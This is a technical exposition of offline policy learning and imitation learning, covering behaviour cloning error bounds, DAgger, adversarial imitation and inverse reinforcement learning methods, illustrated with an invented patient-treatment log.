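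Applying the rule to estimated effects loses |τ(x)| in each context where the estimate has the wrong sign, and nothing elsewhere. The regret is therefore at most the average absolute error of the estimated effects. Accurate estimates guarantee a good policy, but the more accurate of two estimates can still lead to the worse policy. Estimates of +0.01 for mild cases and +0.30 for severe ones have an average error of 0.055, but they lead to treating everyone, which reduces recovery by 0.05. The estimates of −0.01 and +0.90 from the earlier example lead to zero regret, even though their average error is 0.345.

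For this reason many researchers estimate the policy directly. Swaminathan and Joachims cite earlier work showing that fitting a model of outcomes first and then optimising against it generalises poorly. A common compromise is to compute a doubly robust estimate of the treatment effect for each patient, then train a classifier to predict the signs of these estimates, weighting each mistake by the size of the estimate. The estimates are very noisy but correct on average. This method finds the best rule within a chosen class, such as short checklists that a nurse can apply, even when no rule in the class matches the sign of the effect for every kind of patient.

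The two approaches make the same assumptions. If doctors acted on information missing from the log, both give wrong answers. A later section covers this case.

### Offline estimates and live tests

Deploying a policy and measuring its results is the obvious way to check an offline estimate. Online businesses do this with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to the old policy or the new one. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) calls these tests the gold standard for comparing decision systems. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026) says offline estimates are widely recognised as far less accurate than A/B tests. Companies therefore typically use offline estimates to screen candidate policies, then make the final decision with an A/B test.

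Sampling error accounts for part of the gap. Testing the policy of treating only severe cases on 1,000 new patients would measure its value with a standard error of 0.015. Matching that precision takes about 1,600 logged records, or about 7,700 for the policy of treating only mild cases, which the doctors rarely followed. These figures assume correct propensities and a population that has not changed since the log was made.

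Choosing the policy with the highest estimate widens the gap. Suppose an analyst compares 20 equally good policies, each with an independent standard error of 0.043. The highest estimate will exceed the true value by about 0.08 on average, so a live test of the winner will look like a failure even though every estimate was unbiased. Re-estimating the winner's value on records not used to choose it removes this error.

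Direct evidence from live systems is scarcer than theory. Swaminathan and Joachims ran a pilot with the financial company Bloomberg, whose system picked answers to users' queries and logged whether users gave a thumbs up or down. From about 4,000 records, POEM learned a policy with over 30% better feedback than the existing system, while unpenalised weighting learned one that was 3.5% worse. But both figures are propensity-weighted estimates from about 500 held-out records, and Swaminathan and Joachims report no live test of either policy. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) ranks policies with doubly robust estimates from A/B-test logs, then runs the same policies in a simulator with known outcome probabilities. Policies that adapt to the context beat fixed allocations when treatment effects differed between contexts and gained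 little otherwise. A simulator gives exact values to compare the estimates with, but it cannot reproduce users whose tastes change or propensities that were logged incorrectly.

Some researchers now use off-policy methods to improve live tests. Suppose a hospital randomises 1,000 patients between two policies, treating everyone and treating only severe cases. Both policies treat the severe patients, so their recoveries add noise to the comparison but no information about the difference. Comparing the two halves of the trial directly gives a standard error of 0.031, while scaling the difference among mild patients by their share of the population gives 0.021. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* generalises this with importance-weighted estimators that substantially reduce error when the two policies are similar and fall back to the usual difference in means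 when they have no useful overlap. *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing* (2026) also changes how the test collects data. A conventional test assigns each user to a policy and then samples an action from it, whereas this design chooses the action probabilities directly to minimise the variance of the estimated difference.

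## The case for copying the observed policy

Imitation requires less from a log than any method that looks for the best policy. It aims to learn the observed policy, P(A | X), and every entry in the log is a direct example of that policy. Nobody has to record whether patients recovered, decide how many side effects a longer life is worth, or test a half-trained policy on patients. Imitation doesn't require overlap either, since a log in which doctors treat every severe case still shows what they do. With unlimited data, we could learn the observed policy in every context the log covers, so the policy is identified in those contexts.

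The observed policy is often easier to estimate, too. In the patient log, the share of mild patients whom the doctors treated has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. The treatment effect for the same patients has a standard error of 5.4 points, because it is the difference between two recovery rates, one of which is estimated from only 100 people.

In return, the analyst gets a policy close to that of the demonstrator, the agent whose decisions fill the log. Most papers on imitation call this agent the expert, which takes for granted that the agent is good at the job. Write π_E for the demonstrator's policy, π̂ for the copy and π* for the optimal policy. The copy's regret is then

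V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V(π_E)] + [V(π_E) − V(π̂)].

More data brings the copy closer to the demonstrator but does not correct the demonstrator's mistakes. Even a perfect copy of the doctors' policy in the patient log would fall 0.04 short of the optimum. Imitation guarantees concern only V(π_E) − V(π̂), so "regret" in the rest of this section means regret relative to the demonstrator.

### Behaviour cloning

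The simplest way to imitate is behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning with the context as input and the logged action as the label. The usual version minimises log loss. From n episodes of H steps each, it picks the policy in a class Π that maximises

Σᵢ Σₕ ln π(aₕⁱ | xₕⁱ).

For the mild cases in the patient log, the sum is 100 ln p + 400 ln(1 − p), where p is the probability of treatment, and it peaks at p = 0.20. A classifier that minimised the number of wrong predictions would never treat mild patients. Log loss recovers the demonstrator's probabilities and heavily penalises a policy for giving a logged action a very low probability. A logged action with probability 0.5 adds −0.7 to the sum, while one with probability 0.01 adds −4.6.

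Cloning doesn't require knowing how actions change later states. The probability of a whole episode is a product of policy terms and environment terms, and only the policy terms depend on π. Maximising the sum above is therefore maximum likelihood estimation for entire episodes, as Cao and Xie (2026) point out in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*. Language model pretraining applies the same calculation to text.

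### How one error leads to more

Supervised learning assumes that test cases come from the same source as the training cases. That is reasonable for one-off decisions, but in a sequence of decisions the cloned policy's own actions determine which states it encounters.

Suppose a car is trained to imitate a careful driver. The driver stays in the middle of the lane, so the log has no examples of a car with two wheels on the shoulder. If the car steers slightly too far to the right, its view differs a little from anything in the log. Its next prediction is then less reliable, and it may drift further. By the time it reaches the shoulder, it is extrapolating beyond the log. The driver would have corrected the drift at once, but never had to during recording, so the log has no examples of how to recover.

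*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) formalizes this explanation as a bound. Suppose each step has a cost between 0 and 1. Let εₜ be the probability that the clone's action at step t differs from the demonstrator's in the states the demonstrator visits, and let ε be the average of εₜ over the H steps. The proof of the bound has three parts.

1. Until its first mistake, the clone has visited exactly the states the demonstrator would have visited. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ.
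2. After that mistake, assume the worst, which is that the clone pays the full cost of 1 in each of the H − t + 1 steps that remain.
3. The expected extra cost is then at most Σₜ εₜ(H − t + 1), which is at most H Σₜ εₜ = H²ε.

The loss can grow with H² because a longer horizon gives the clone more chances to err and more steps to lose after each error. If the clone errs once in a thousand steps and never recovers, it loses 4.9 steps on average over a horizon of 100 and 18.8 over a horizon of 200, so doubling the horizon nearly quadruples the loss. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the losses would be 0.1 and 0.2. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites problems in which a policy with error rate ε does incur extra loss of order H²ε, so the quadratic growth is not an artefact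 of the proof.

### DAgger and recoverability

The missing data are the actions the demonstrator would take in states that only the learner reaches. Ross and colleagues proposed collecting these data with DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), an algorithm that works in rounds.

1. Train a policy on the demonstrator's own episodes.
2. Run that policy and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the demonstrator what to do in each of those states.
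4. Add the answers to the dataset, train a new policy on everything collected so far, and go back to step 2.

In the early rounds, the demonstrator can take over some of the steps to avoid spending time on states that a poor first policy would reach but a better one wouldn't. At the end, the analyst keeps the policy that did best on validation data.

The guarantee depends on u, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Suppose the learner takes the first t steps of an episode and the demonstrator finishes it. Moving the handover from step t to step t + 1 changes the expected cost only if the learner's extra action differs from the demonstrator's, and then by at most u. Moving the handover from the start of the episode to the end takes H such moves. If ε is the learner's error rate in the states that the learner itself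 visits, its total cost therefore exceeds the demonstrator's by at most uHε.

Recoverability means that u stays small as the horizon grows. It holds on an ordinary road, where a good driver who takes over a drifting car can return it to its lane within seconds. With u = 3, H = 100 and ε = 0.001, DAgger's bound is 0.3, compared with 10 for cloning's H²ε bound. On a mountain road without a barrier, one wrong turn can ruin the rest of the trip. Then u is of order H, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than cloning's.

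Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a human demonstrator and on Super Mario Bros. with a near-optimal planner as the demonstrator. It outperformed earlier imitation methods on both. However, their guarantee requires roughly uH rounds, up to logarithmic factors, and the demonstrator has to be available throughout to say what to do in situations the learner's actions led to. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the demonstrator's task as deciding whether the learner's action was right and, if not, what the learner should have done. A finished log cannot provide these corrections. A hospital would also have to let an unproven policy treat patients to find out where it goes wrong.

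### The log-loss bound

For years, the H² bound was the standard explanation for the failures of cloning. Foster, Block and Misra revised that explanation in 2024 with an analysis of log loss that treats each episode as a single observation.

The argument starts from the fact that log-loss cloning is maximum likelihood estimation for whole episodes. Measure the gap between the clone's episodes and the demonstrator's by the squared Hellinger distance, D² = Σ (√P_E − √P̂)², where P_E and P̂ are the probabilities of an episode under the two policies and the sum runs over all possible episodes. If the demonstrator's policy belongs to the class Π, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

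D² ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n,

as Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) restate the result in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. The horizon doesn't appear in it.

Now suppose the demonstrator is deterministic. Let q be the probability that the clone reproduces every one of the demonstrator's actions along a given episode, so that P̂ = qP_E for that episode. A little algebra gives D² = 2 − 2E[√q], where the expectation is over the demonstrator's episodes. Since 2 − 2√q is never less than 1 − q, the probability that the clone departs from the demonstrator at any point in an episode is at most D². If a departure costs at most R, the largest possible total outcome of an episode, then

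V(π_E) − V(π̂) ≤ 2R ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

The classical analysis bounds the error rate per step, then multiplies by the horizon H twice, once to cover every step and once for the reward a mistake can lose. The new analysis directly bounds the probability of making any mistake during an episode, so the horizon can enter only through the lost reward.

With a horizon of 100 and dense rewards of up to 1 per step, R is 100. Ignoring constants, the factor multiplying ln|Π|/n is 10,000 under the old bound and 100 under the new one. If ln|Π| is 20 and the log holds 10,000 episodes, the bound on lost reward falls from 20 steps' worth to 0.2. If the only reward is 1 for success or 0 for failure at the end, R is 1 and the new factor is 1 at any horizon.

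This improvement depends on sharing parameters across steps. If a neural network uses the same weights at every step, the complexity of its policy class, ln|Π|, need not grow with H. With a separate rule for each step, ln|Π| is H times as large and the quadratic growth returns. Cao and Xie cite an earlier lower bound of order H²/n for tabular problems, in which the learner estimates a separate entry for every state, so the old pessimism was partly correct for that setting.

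Demonstrators who randomise are harder to copy. The regret is then of order R√(ln|Π|/n), which with R = 1 and the numbers above is 0.045 instead of 0.002, and halving it takes four times as many episodes. The clone has to match the demonstrator's proportions, and estimated proportions converge at the rate 1/√n, whereas a single departure from a deterministic demonstrator is visible in the data. In the patient log, a clone that treats 78% of severe cases instead of 80% loses 0.003 in value. Cao and Xie note that the slower rate is unavoidable if the demonstrator may be suboptimal. If the demonstrator mixes only between equally good actions, wrong proportions do not reduce the value.

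Foster, Block and Misra also tested log-loss clones at different horizons. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and on an Atari game, regret did not grow with episode length. Their language experiment used transformers that complete sequences of matched brackets. Longer bracket sequences can require a more complex policy, so the horizon can still affect the bound through ln|Π|, even though the bound has no separate horizon term.

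Under the same assumptions, no online method, including DAgger, can improve on log-loss cloning in the worst case. Yet online methods often do better in practice, and *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the central puzzle of the field. Some of the advantage comes from recoverable problems, which worst-case bounds do not account for. Much of the work since 2024 examines whether the theorem's assumptions explain the rest.

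### Matching distributions instead of actions

A learner can also deal with unfamiliar states by trying to match the demonstrator's distribution of states and actions, instead of predicting each action separately. A policy's value is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of each pair's frequency times its reward, so two policies that produce the same pairs equally often have the same value under every reward function.

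Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, does this with two components. A classifier learns to separate the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the learner's. The learner then receives a high artificial reward for pairs that look like the demonstrator's and improves its policy by reinforcement learning. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, write the general objective as

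min over π, max over r, of V_r(π_E) − V_r(π),

where r ranges over a class of candidate rewards. The learner minimises its shortfall under whichever reward makes that shortfall largest.

This gives the learner guidance where cloning gives none. For the car on the shoulder, the log has no action to copy, but steering back to the lane leads to states that the driver often visited, so it earns artificial reward. The learner needs to know the dynamics to discover this. GAIL learns about them by running its policies in the environment or a simulator. These trials need no reward signal, but they produce data that the log does not contain. An analyst could instead fit a model of the dynamics to the log, but that model would be least reliable in the states that the demonstrator avoided.

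Li and colleagues work out how much the extra interaction helps. Suppose the total reward of an episode is scaled to at most 1, and the demonstrator's total reward has variance σ_E². To come within ε of a stochastic demonstrator, cloning needs on the order of σ_E² ln|Π|/ε² demonstrations. Their adversarial method needs on the order of σ_E² ln|ℛ|/ε², where ℛ is the class of candidate rewards, plus a number of trial episodes that depends on how complicated the dynamics are. Interaction therefore reduces the number of demonstrations needed when the reward is simpler to describe than the policy. If ln|Π| were 700 and ln|ℛ| were 7, the adversarial method would need a hundredth as many demonstrations. This agrees with the common finding that adversarial imitation has its largest advantage over cloning when demonstrations are few.

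### Continuous actions

The log-loss bound relies on the clone reproducing the demonstrator's actions exactly, with high probability. This is possible for moves in a board game but not for steering angles, where predicting 12.01 degrees instead of 12 counts as a mismatch. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) illustrate the problem in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* with a smooth function on an interval. From n exact samples, a learner can estimate the function to within about 1/n, but in the worst case its estimate is exactly right with probability zero.

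Small errors can compound exponentially even when the physical system is stable. Simchowitz and colleagues prove this by constructing problems in which the demonstrator is smooth and deterministic, and disturbances fade exponentially both when nobody acts and when the demonstrator is in control. For any learner restricted to smooth policies with at most a fixed amount of added noise, the deployment error can still be at least a constant times 1.05^H times the best achievable training error, up to a cap that depends on how smooth the learned policy is. Here H is the horizon, and 1.05^H is about 130 when H is 100 and about 17,000 when H is 200.

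A one-dimensional example illustrates the idea behind the proof. With state x and action u, the next state is 0.5x + u in system A and 0.5x − u in system B. The demonstrator uses u = −1.2x in A and u = 1.2x in B. Either way the next state is −0.7x, so disturbances shrink. But if a learner uses A's rule in B, the next state is 1.7x, and a disturbance of 0.001 grows to 0.2 in ten steps. If all the demonstrations stay at x = 0, the learner cannot tell from the log which system produced it. Doing nothing would be safe in this example, but in the real construction it is a poor imitation in the states the demonstrator visits, and a learner that imitates well there destabilises one of the two systems.

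The result covers every method that learns from demonstrations alone and returns a policy of this simple kind, including inverse reinforcement learning without interaction and offline methods that also see the costs. In a simulation of the construction, doing nothing and acting at random at first produced larger errors than the trained policies. Over longer runs, both did better than every trained policy because their errors did not accumulate.

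Plain cloning avoids exponential error growth if the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out over the state space. A learner that knows the dynamics can instead restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable. The construction can also fail for more flexible policies, such as diffusion policies, which generate actions from a learned distribution, and action chunking, in which the policy predicts several actions at once and executes them without observing the state in between. If the system is unstable, no method can avoid exponential error growth without interaction. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues from this impossibility that engineers should change how they collect demonstrations and execute actions, because changing the learning procedure alone isn't enough.

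Engineers often avoid continuous actions by rounding them to a finite list, which also lets them use transformers. Cao and Xie show that the rounding error grows only polynomially with the horizon if the dynamics are stable and the rounded policy's action probabilities change gradually from state to state. Dividing each action dimension into equal bins tends to preserve this smoothness. A learned codebook can lose it and cause large regret, even with a smaller average error on the demonstrations. More data does not remove the rounding error, because the clone executes the rounded action while the log records what happened after the original one.

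Action chunking now appears in nearly every large robot-learning system. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) shows that reducing the number of decisions is not essential to its benefit, although the usual explanation is that fewer decisions give errors fewer chances to compound. On 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, the best predictor of a person's current action was the camera image from ten steps earlier, not the current one, which suggests that people act with a delay. A policy that chose a new action at every step from an old image did as well as chunking or better on these tasks. In other settings, the delay only partly explained chunking's advantage. There, a chunking policy also behaved like an ensemble, because it had learned to predict actions at many different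 delays. Executing it with random delays matched ordinary chunking in all the simulated and real settings tested.

Many robots pass the policy's output to a controller that pulls the arm towards a target position, with adjustable stiffness and damping. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) shows that the risk of failure depends on the validation loss multiplied by how strongly the controller amplifies errors, so the settings with the lowest validation loss can be the wrong ones. Seo's bounds are tightest for compliant, heavily damped controllers and loosest for stiff, lightly damped ones.

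### Misspecified classes and noisy demonstrators

The log-loss bound also assumes that Π contains the demonstrator's policy. A small network may not be able to represent a complicated policy, and a policy that depends only on the current state cannot copy a demonstrator whose actions also depend on the past. In such cases, the most one can ask for is a clone nearly as close to the demonstrator as the best policy in Π. Rohatgi and colleagues measure the shortfall by a factor C, where the clone's D² is at most C times the smallest D² in Π, plus an error that vanishes with more data.

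For log-loss cloning, C grows at least in proportion to the horizon. If the best policy in the class has D² = 0.001 and the horizon is 100, the clone's D² can be of order 0.1 even with unlimited data. In the worst case, C is infinite, because a policy that gives zero probability to even one logged action has infinite log loss. A single unusual log entry can therefore rule out an otherwise excellent policy.

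Rohatgi and colleagues improve the worst case by smoothing the loss and adding a form of cross-validation, which reduces C to roughly H. The smoothing requires the demonstrator's action probabilities, so it suits logs that store propensities. They also prove that no objective that adds up a separate loss for each step can do substantially better, including those in DAgger-style methods. A different estimator achieves a constant C at any horizon, so the log contains enough information to avoid the amplification, but computing this estimator is impractical. They show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can come close to a constant C for a simple class of sequence models.

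Sriraman and colleagues study a demonstrator who, at each step, follows a good policy with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws an action from some noise distribution. The learner tries to match the good policy without these slips. The doctors in the patient log fit this description if they meant to treat only severe cases but settled 40% of their decisions by tossing a coin, which gives exactly the observed 20% and 80%. For one-off decisions, the learner can easily remove this noise by always taking the doctors' more common action, which gives a value of 0.60, the optimum. But we can't tell from the logged actions whether the rarer choices were slips.

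Even slight noise makes learning from a log much harder over a long horizon. With η = 0.05, only 0.6% of 100-step episodes contain no slips, and the rest drift into states that the good policy would not have reached. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of episodes needed to learn from a fixed log grows like (1 − η)^(−H), even if the learner knows the noise distribution exactly. For H = 100, this factor is about 170 when η = 0.05 and nearly five billion when η = 0.2. If the learner can query the same noisy demonstrator in the states the learner itself reaches, the requirement grows only as H²/(1 − η)². Interaction is therefore far more powerful than a log in this setting, although the two are equivalent in the worst case for a clean demonstrator.

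Their experiments used language models as both demonstrator and learner. In one task, the demonstrator added 31 numbers modulo 7 and made random errors 20% of the time. In another, it solved grade-school mathematics problems and sampled its answers very erratically. Their query-based method was competitive with cloning when the demonstrator was clean and clearly better when it was noisy.

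## The case for inferring the reward behind the decisions

A copied policy shows what the agent does in each situation, but not why. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the reason, in the form of a reward. For example, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used GPS records of more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. It treated the road network as a decision problem with over 300,000 road segments as states. It described each route by 22 quantities, such as miles of interstate and number of left turns, and estimated each quantity's weight in the reward.

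Those 22 weights replace a policy that would need an entry for every junction and every destination. They also apply to destinations missing from the log, because the researchers assumed that drivers dislike a hard left turn equally wherever they are going. People can interpret the weights by converting them into seconds, which shows how much time a driver would give up to avoid a turn or a mile of local road. On trips held out from training, the predicted route covered 79% of the distance the driver travelled, compared with 72% for a model that always picked the fastest route.

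Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that because the field of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", it is natural to learn the reward from a demonstration. Repeating an expert's path down a highway would fail, since the traffic is different each time, but the expert's trade-off between speed and safe distance still applies. Economists want to infer rewards for a related reason. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL and Dynamic Discrete Choice Model*, give the example of a firm that wants to know how customers would respond to a coupon. The firm cannot predict this by copying the customers' past behaviour, because the coupon changes what they are choosing between. If it estimates their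 reward, it can add the coupon's value and work out the new behaviour.

All of this requires the right reward, but many rewards can fit the same behaviour, as a later section discusses. The methods below differ mainly in how they choose among those rewards.

### The rewards that make a policy optimal

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started by describing every reward for which a given policy is optimal. Suppose the reward depends only on the state and the analyst knows the dynamics. Let R be the vector of rewards, P_a the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, and P_π the matrix under the observed policy. The value of following the policy satisfies V = R + γP_πV, so V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R. The policy is optimal if switching to another action never leads to better states on average:

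(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Suppose the patients in the invented log return every month, and their chance of a mild case next month equals the recovery rate in the log (for mild patients, 70% untreated and 60% treated; for severe ones, 20% and 50%). The doctors treat every severe case and no mild ones. In both states, their choice makes a mild case next month more likely, so the inequalities reduce to R(mild) ≥ R(severe). We learn that the doctors don't prefer severe illness, but not how much they care about avoiding it. A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies the inequalities, because it makes every policy optimal.

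Ng and Russell used a linear programme to choose among the rewards that make the observed decisions optimal. It finds a reward that makes the observed action better than the second-best action by as much as possible, with limits on the size of the rewards. This is a sensible convention, but the data don't support it over any other.

Imperfect demonstrators cause a worse problem. The doctors in the actual log sometimes treat and sometimes don't, in both mild and severe cases. A policy that mixes two actions is optimal only if both are equally good, which in this example requires R(mild) = R(severe). The method would therefore infer a reward that doesn't depend on how ill the patient is.

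### Matching expected features

Abbeel and Ng avoided the problem of finding the true reward by aiming only for a policy that performs as well as the expert's. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s), where each feature lies between 0 and 1. A feature might record whether the car is in the middle lane or has just hit something. The value of a policy is then

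V(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ w · φ(sₜ)] = w · μ(π), where μ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ)].

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature expectations, which are the discounted amounts of each feature it produces. For any weights w,

|V(π) − V(π_E)| = |w · (μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖.

If the learner's feature expectations are within ε of the expert's, its value is within ε of the expert's for every weight vector w of length at most 1. The expert's own weights are among these, so the analyst does not need to know them.

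The algorithm finds such a policy as follows.

1. It starts with an arbitrary policy and computes its feature expectations.
2. It finds the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is at most ε, it stops.
4. Otherwise, it uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to the list and returns to step 2.

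Step 2 is the same optimisation that a support vector machine uses to separate two groups of points, so researchers call the method max-margin. When the algorithm stops, some mixture of the listed policies matches the expert to within ε. To follow the mixture, the learner draws one policy at random at the start of each episode and keeps to it.

With k features, 2k ln(2k/δ)/(ε(1 − γ))² demonstrations are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ. For 10 features, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and a tolerance of 1 on a total reward of at most 10, that is about 12,000 episodes. This number doesn't depend on the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy. However, a log alone is not enough to run the method, because steps 1 and 4 require known dynamics or a simulator.

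The guarantee also depends on having the right features. In the one-step patient log, suppose the only feature is whether a patient received treatment. The doctors treated half of all patients, so treating a random half matches their feature expectations exactly. But random treatment gives a recovery rate of 50%, compared with the doctors' 56%, because recovery depends on which patients are treated.

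Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward. It uses reward weights to guide the search for a policy, and the final weights need not describe what the expert wanted. The method is therefore better evidence that inferring rewards helps with imitation than that it lets us inspect an agent's aims.

### The maximum-entropy model

Many different policies can match the same feature expectations. Ziebart and colleagues use the principle of maximum entropy to choose among them. They take the most random distribution over paths that still matches those expectations, so that they add no preferences that the data don't require. When each action has only one possible outcome, a path's probability is proportional to exp(θ · f), where f lists the path's total for each feature and θ is a vector of weights. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and paths with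 lower reward are less likely but still possible.

When outcomes are uncertain, the same formula models an agent that expects to be lucky. Suppose a safe action has reward 1, while a risky one leads to +4 or −4 with equal chance. If we weight each path by its probability times the exponential of its reward, the risky action gets 0.5e⁴ + 0.5e⁻⁴ = 27.3 and the safe one e¹ = 2.7. The model then predicts the risky action 91% of the time, although its average reward is 0, lower than the safe action's. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains the standard correction, which maximises only the randomness of the agent's choices, not that of the environment. With this correction, the risky action has probability e⁰/(e⁰ + e¹), or 27%.

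The corrected model chooses the policy that maximises the causal entropy

H(π) = E[−Σₜ γᵗ ln π(aₜ | sₜ)], subject to μ(π) = μ_E,

where the features can now depend on the action as well as the state. Attach a multiplier θⱼ to each feature constraint. The objective becomes H(π) + θ · (μ(π) − μ_E), and since μ_E is fixed, the best policy maximises the expected discounted sum of θ · φ(s, a) − ln π(a | s). This is the problem of an agent with reward r(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a) that also gets a bonus for randomising. The multipliers for the constraints are the reward weights.

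To solve it, let Q(s, a) be the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. In each state, the agent picks probabilities q_a that sum to one and maximise Σₐ q_a(Q(s, a) − ln q_a). Setting the derivative to zero gives Q(s, a) − ln q_a − 1 − η = 0, where η is the multiplier for the constraint that the probabilities sum to one. So q_a is proportional to exp Q(s, a), and

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)),

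V(s) = ln Σₐ exp Q(s, a),

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′) | s, a].

The first line is the softmax policy, and the other two make up the soft Bellman equation. The soft version replaces the ordinary Bellman equation's maximum over actions with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which exceeds the maximum by at most the logarithm of the number of actions.

In a one-step problem there is no next state, so Q equals r. Taking the logarithm of the policy for each action and subtracting cancels V:

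ln π(1 | x) − ln π(0 | x) = r(x, 1) − r(x, 0).

This is why the log-odds of treatment in the patient log could serve as rewards. With more than one step, the log-odds equal the difference in Q, which combines the immediate reward with the value of everything that follows.

The analyst can fit θ by gradient ascent. In each round, the algorithm solves the soft Bellman equation for the current weights, computes the feature expectations and moves θ in the direction μ_E − μ(π). In the one-step patient log, suppose one feature marks treated mild patients, who make up 10% of the log, and the other marks treated severe patients, who make up 40%. With both weights at zero, the model assigns treatment to half of each group, so each feature has an expectation of 25%. The first step therefore lowers the weight for mild cases and raises the weight for severe cases. The weights converge to the log-odds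 of treatment in each group, −1.39 for mild cases and +1.39 for severe cases.

Following the same gradient maximises the likelihood of the logged actions. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) proves that maximum likelihood is the dual of the maximum-entropy problem when the reward is linear in its features. The likelihood version can also use a neural network as the reward. Gleave and Toyer note that the feature-matching argument no longer applies in that case, although the method still seems to work well in practice.

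### Bayesian inference over rewards

Maximum-entropy methods usually return a single reward. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, returns a probability distribution over rewards:

P(R | log) ∝ P(R) ∏ᵢ exp(αQ*_R(sᵢ, aᵢ)) / Σ_b exp(αQ*_R(sᵢ, b)).

P(R) is the analyst's prior, Q*_R(s, a) is the value of taking action a and acting optimally afterwards, and α measures how reliably the agent picks better actions. The analyst can't separate α from the scale of the reward using the log alone, since doubling one and halving the other leaves every probability unchanged.

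With α = 1, a flat prior and a reward of zero for not treating, the patient log gives a posterior for the reward of treating severe patients that is centred near 1.39, with a standard deviation of 0.11. If the log had only ten severe patients, eight of them treated, the standard deviation would be about 0.9. More data reduces this uncertainty, but when two rewards predict the same behaviour, the prior alone determines their relative probability.

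The analyst can also use the posterior to choose the policy with the highest average value. A policy's value is linear in the reward, so its average value over the posterior equals its value under the posterior mean reward, and the analyst only has to plan for that one reward. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* (2025) classes this as an average-case approach. It classes maximum-entropy methods as best-case because they pick one compatible reward arbitrarily and act on it. Worst-case methods choose the policy that loses least under the least favourable compatible reward.

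The computation required has limited the Bayesian approach, since each candidate reward requires solving a planning problem. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated it only in fairly simple environments, such as small, discrete ones. Ziebart and colleagues also object to its model of choice. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. If a driver chooses a first road by the value of the best route beyond it, the two first roads are equally likely, so the driver takes the third route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. In the maximum-entropy model, each route has probability one third because the soft value of the shared road counts both routes beyond it. The difference was small on the taxi data, where the model based on best routes matched 77.3% of the distance and the maximum-entropy model matched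 78.8%.

### Dynamic discrete choice

Economists had been estimating the same model since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. Before each decision in their version, the agent sees a private shock εₐ for each action, such as a patient's reluctance to take a drug, and picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + εₐ. The choices look random only because the analyst never sees the shocks.

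The usual assumption is that the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail. A Gumbel variable with location ν is below x with probability exp(−e^(−(x−ν))). The largest of several independent ones is below x only if all of them are, and multiplying the probabilities gives

∏ₐ exp(−e^(−(x−νₐ))) = exp(−e^(−x) Σₐ e^(νₐ)),

which is another Gumbel distribution, with location ln Σₐ e^(νₐ). If the shocks have mean zero, the expected value of the best option is therefore ln Σₐ exp Q(s, a), the same V(s) as before. A standard integral shows that action a is best with probability exp Q(s, a)/Σ_b exp Q(s, b), which is the softmax policy. Both models thus have the same soft Bellman equation and the same choice probabilities. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, concludes that no log of states, actions and next states can distinguish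 them.

In the economists' model, the entropy bonus is also the expected shock for the action the agent chooses. Given that the agent chose action a, the expected shock for that action is −ln π(a | s). It is larger for less likely actions, because an agent who takes one must usually have had a strong private reason. Averaging over actions gives exactly the entropy, which for the mild patients is 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.8 × 0.22 = 0.50.

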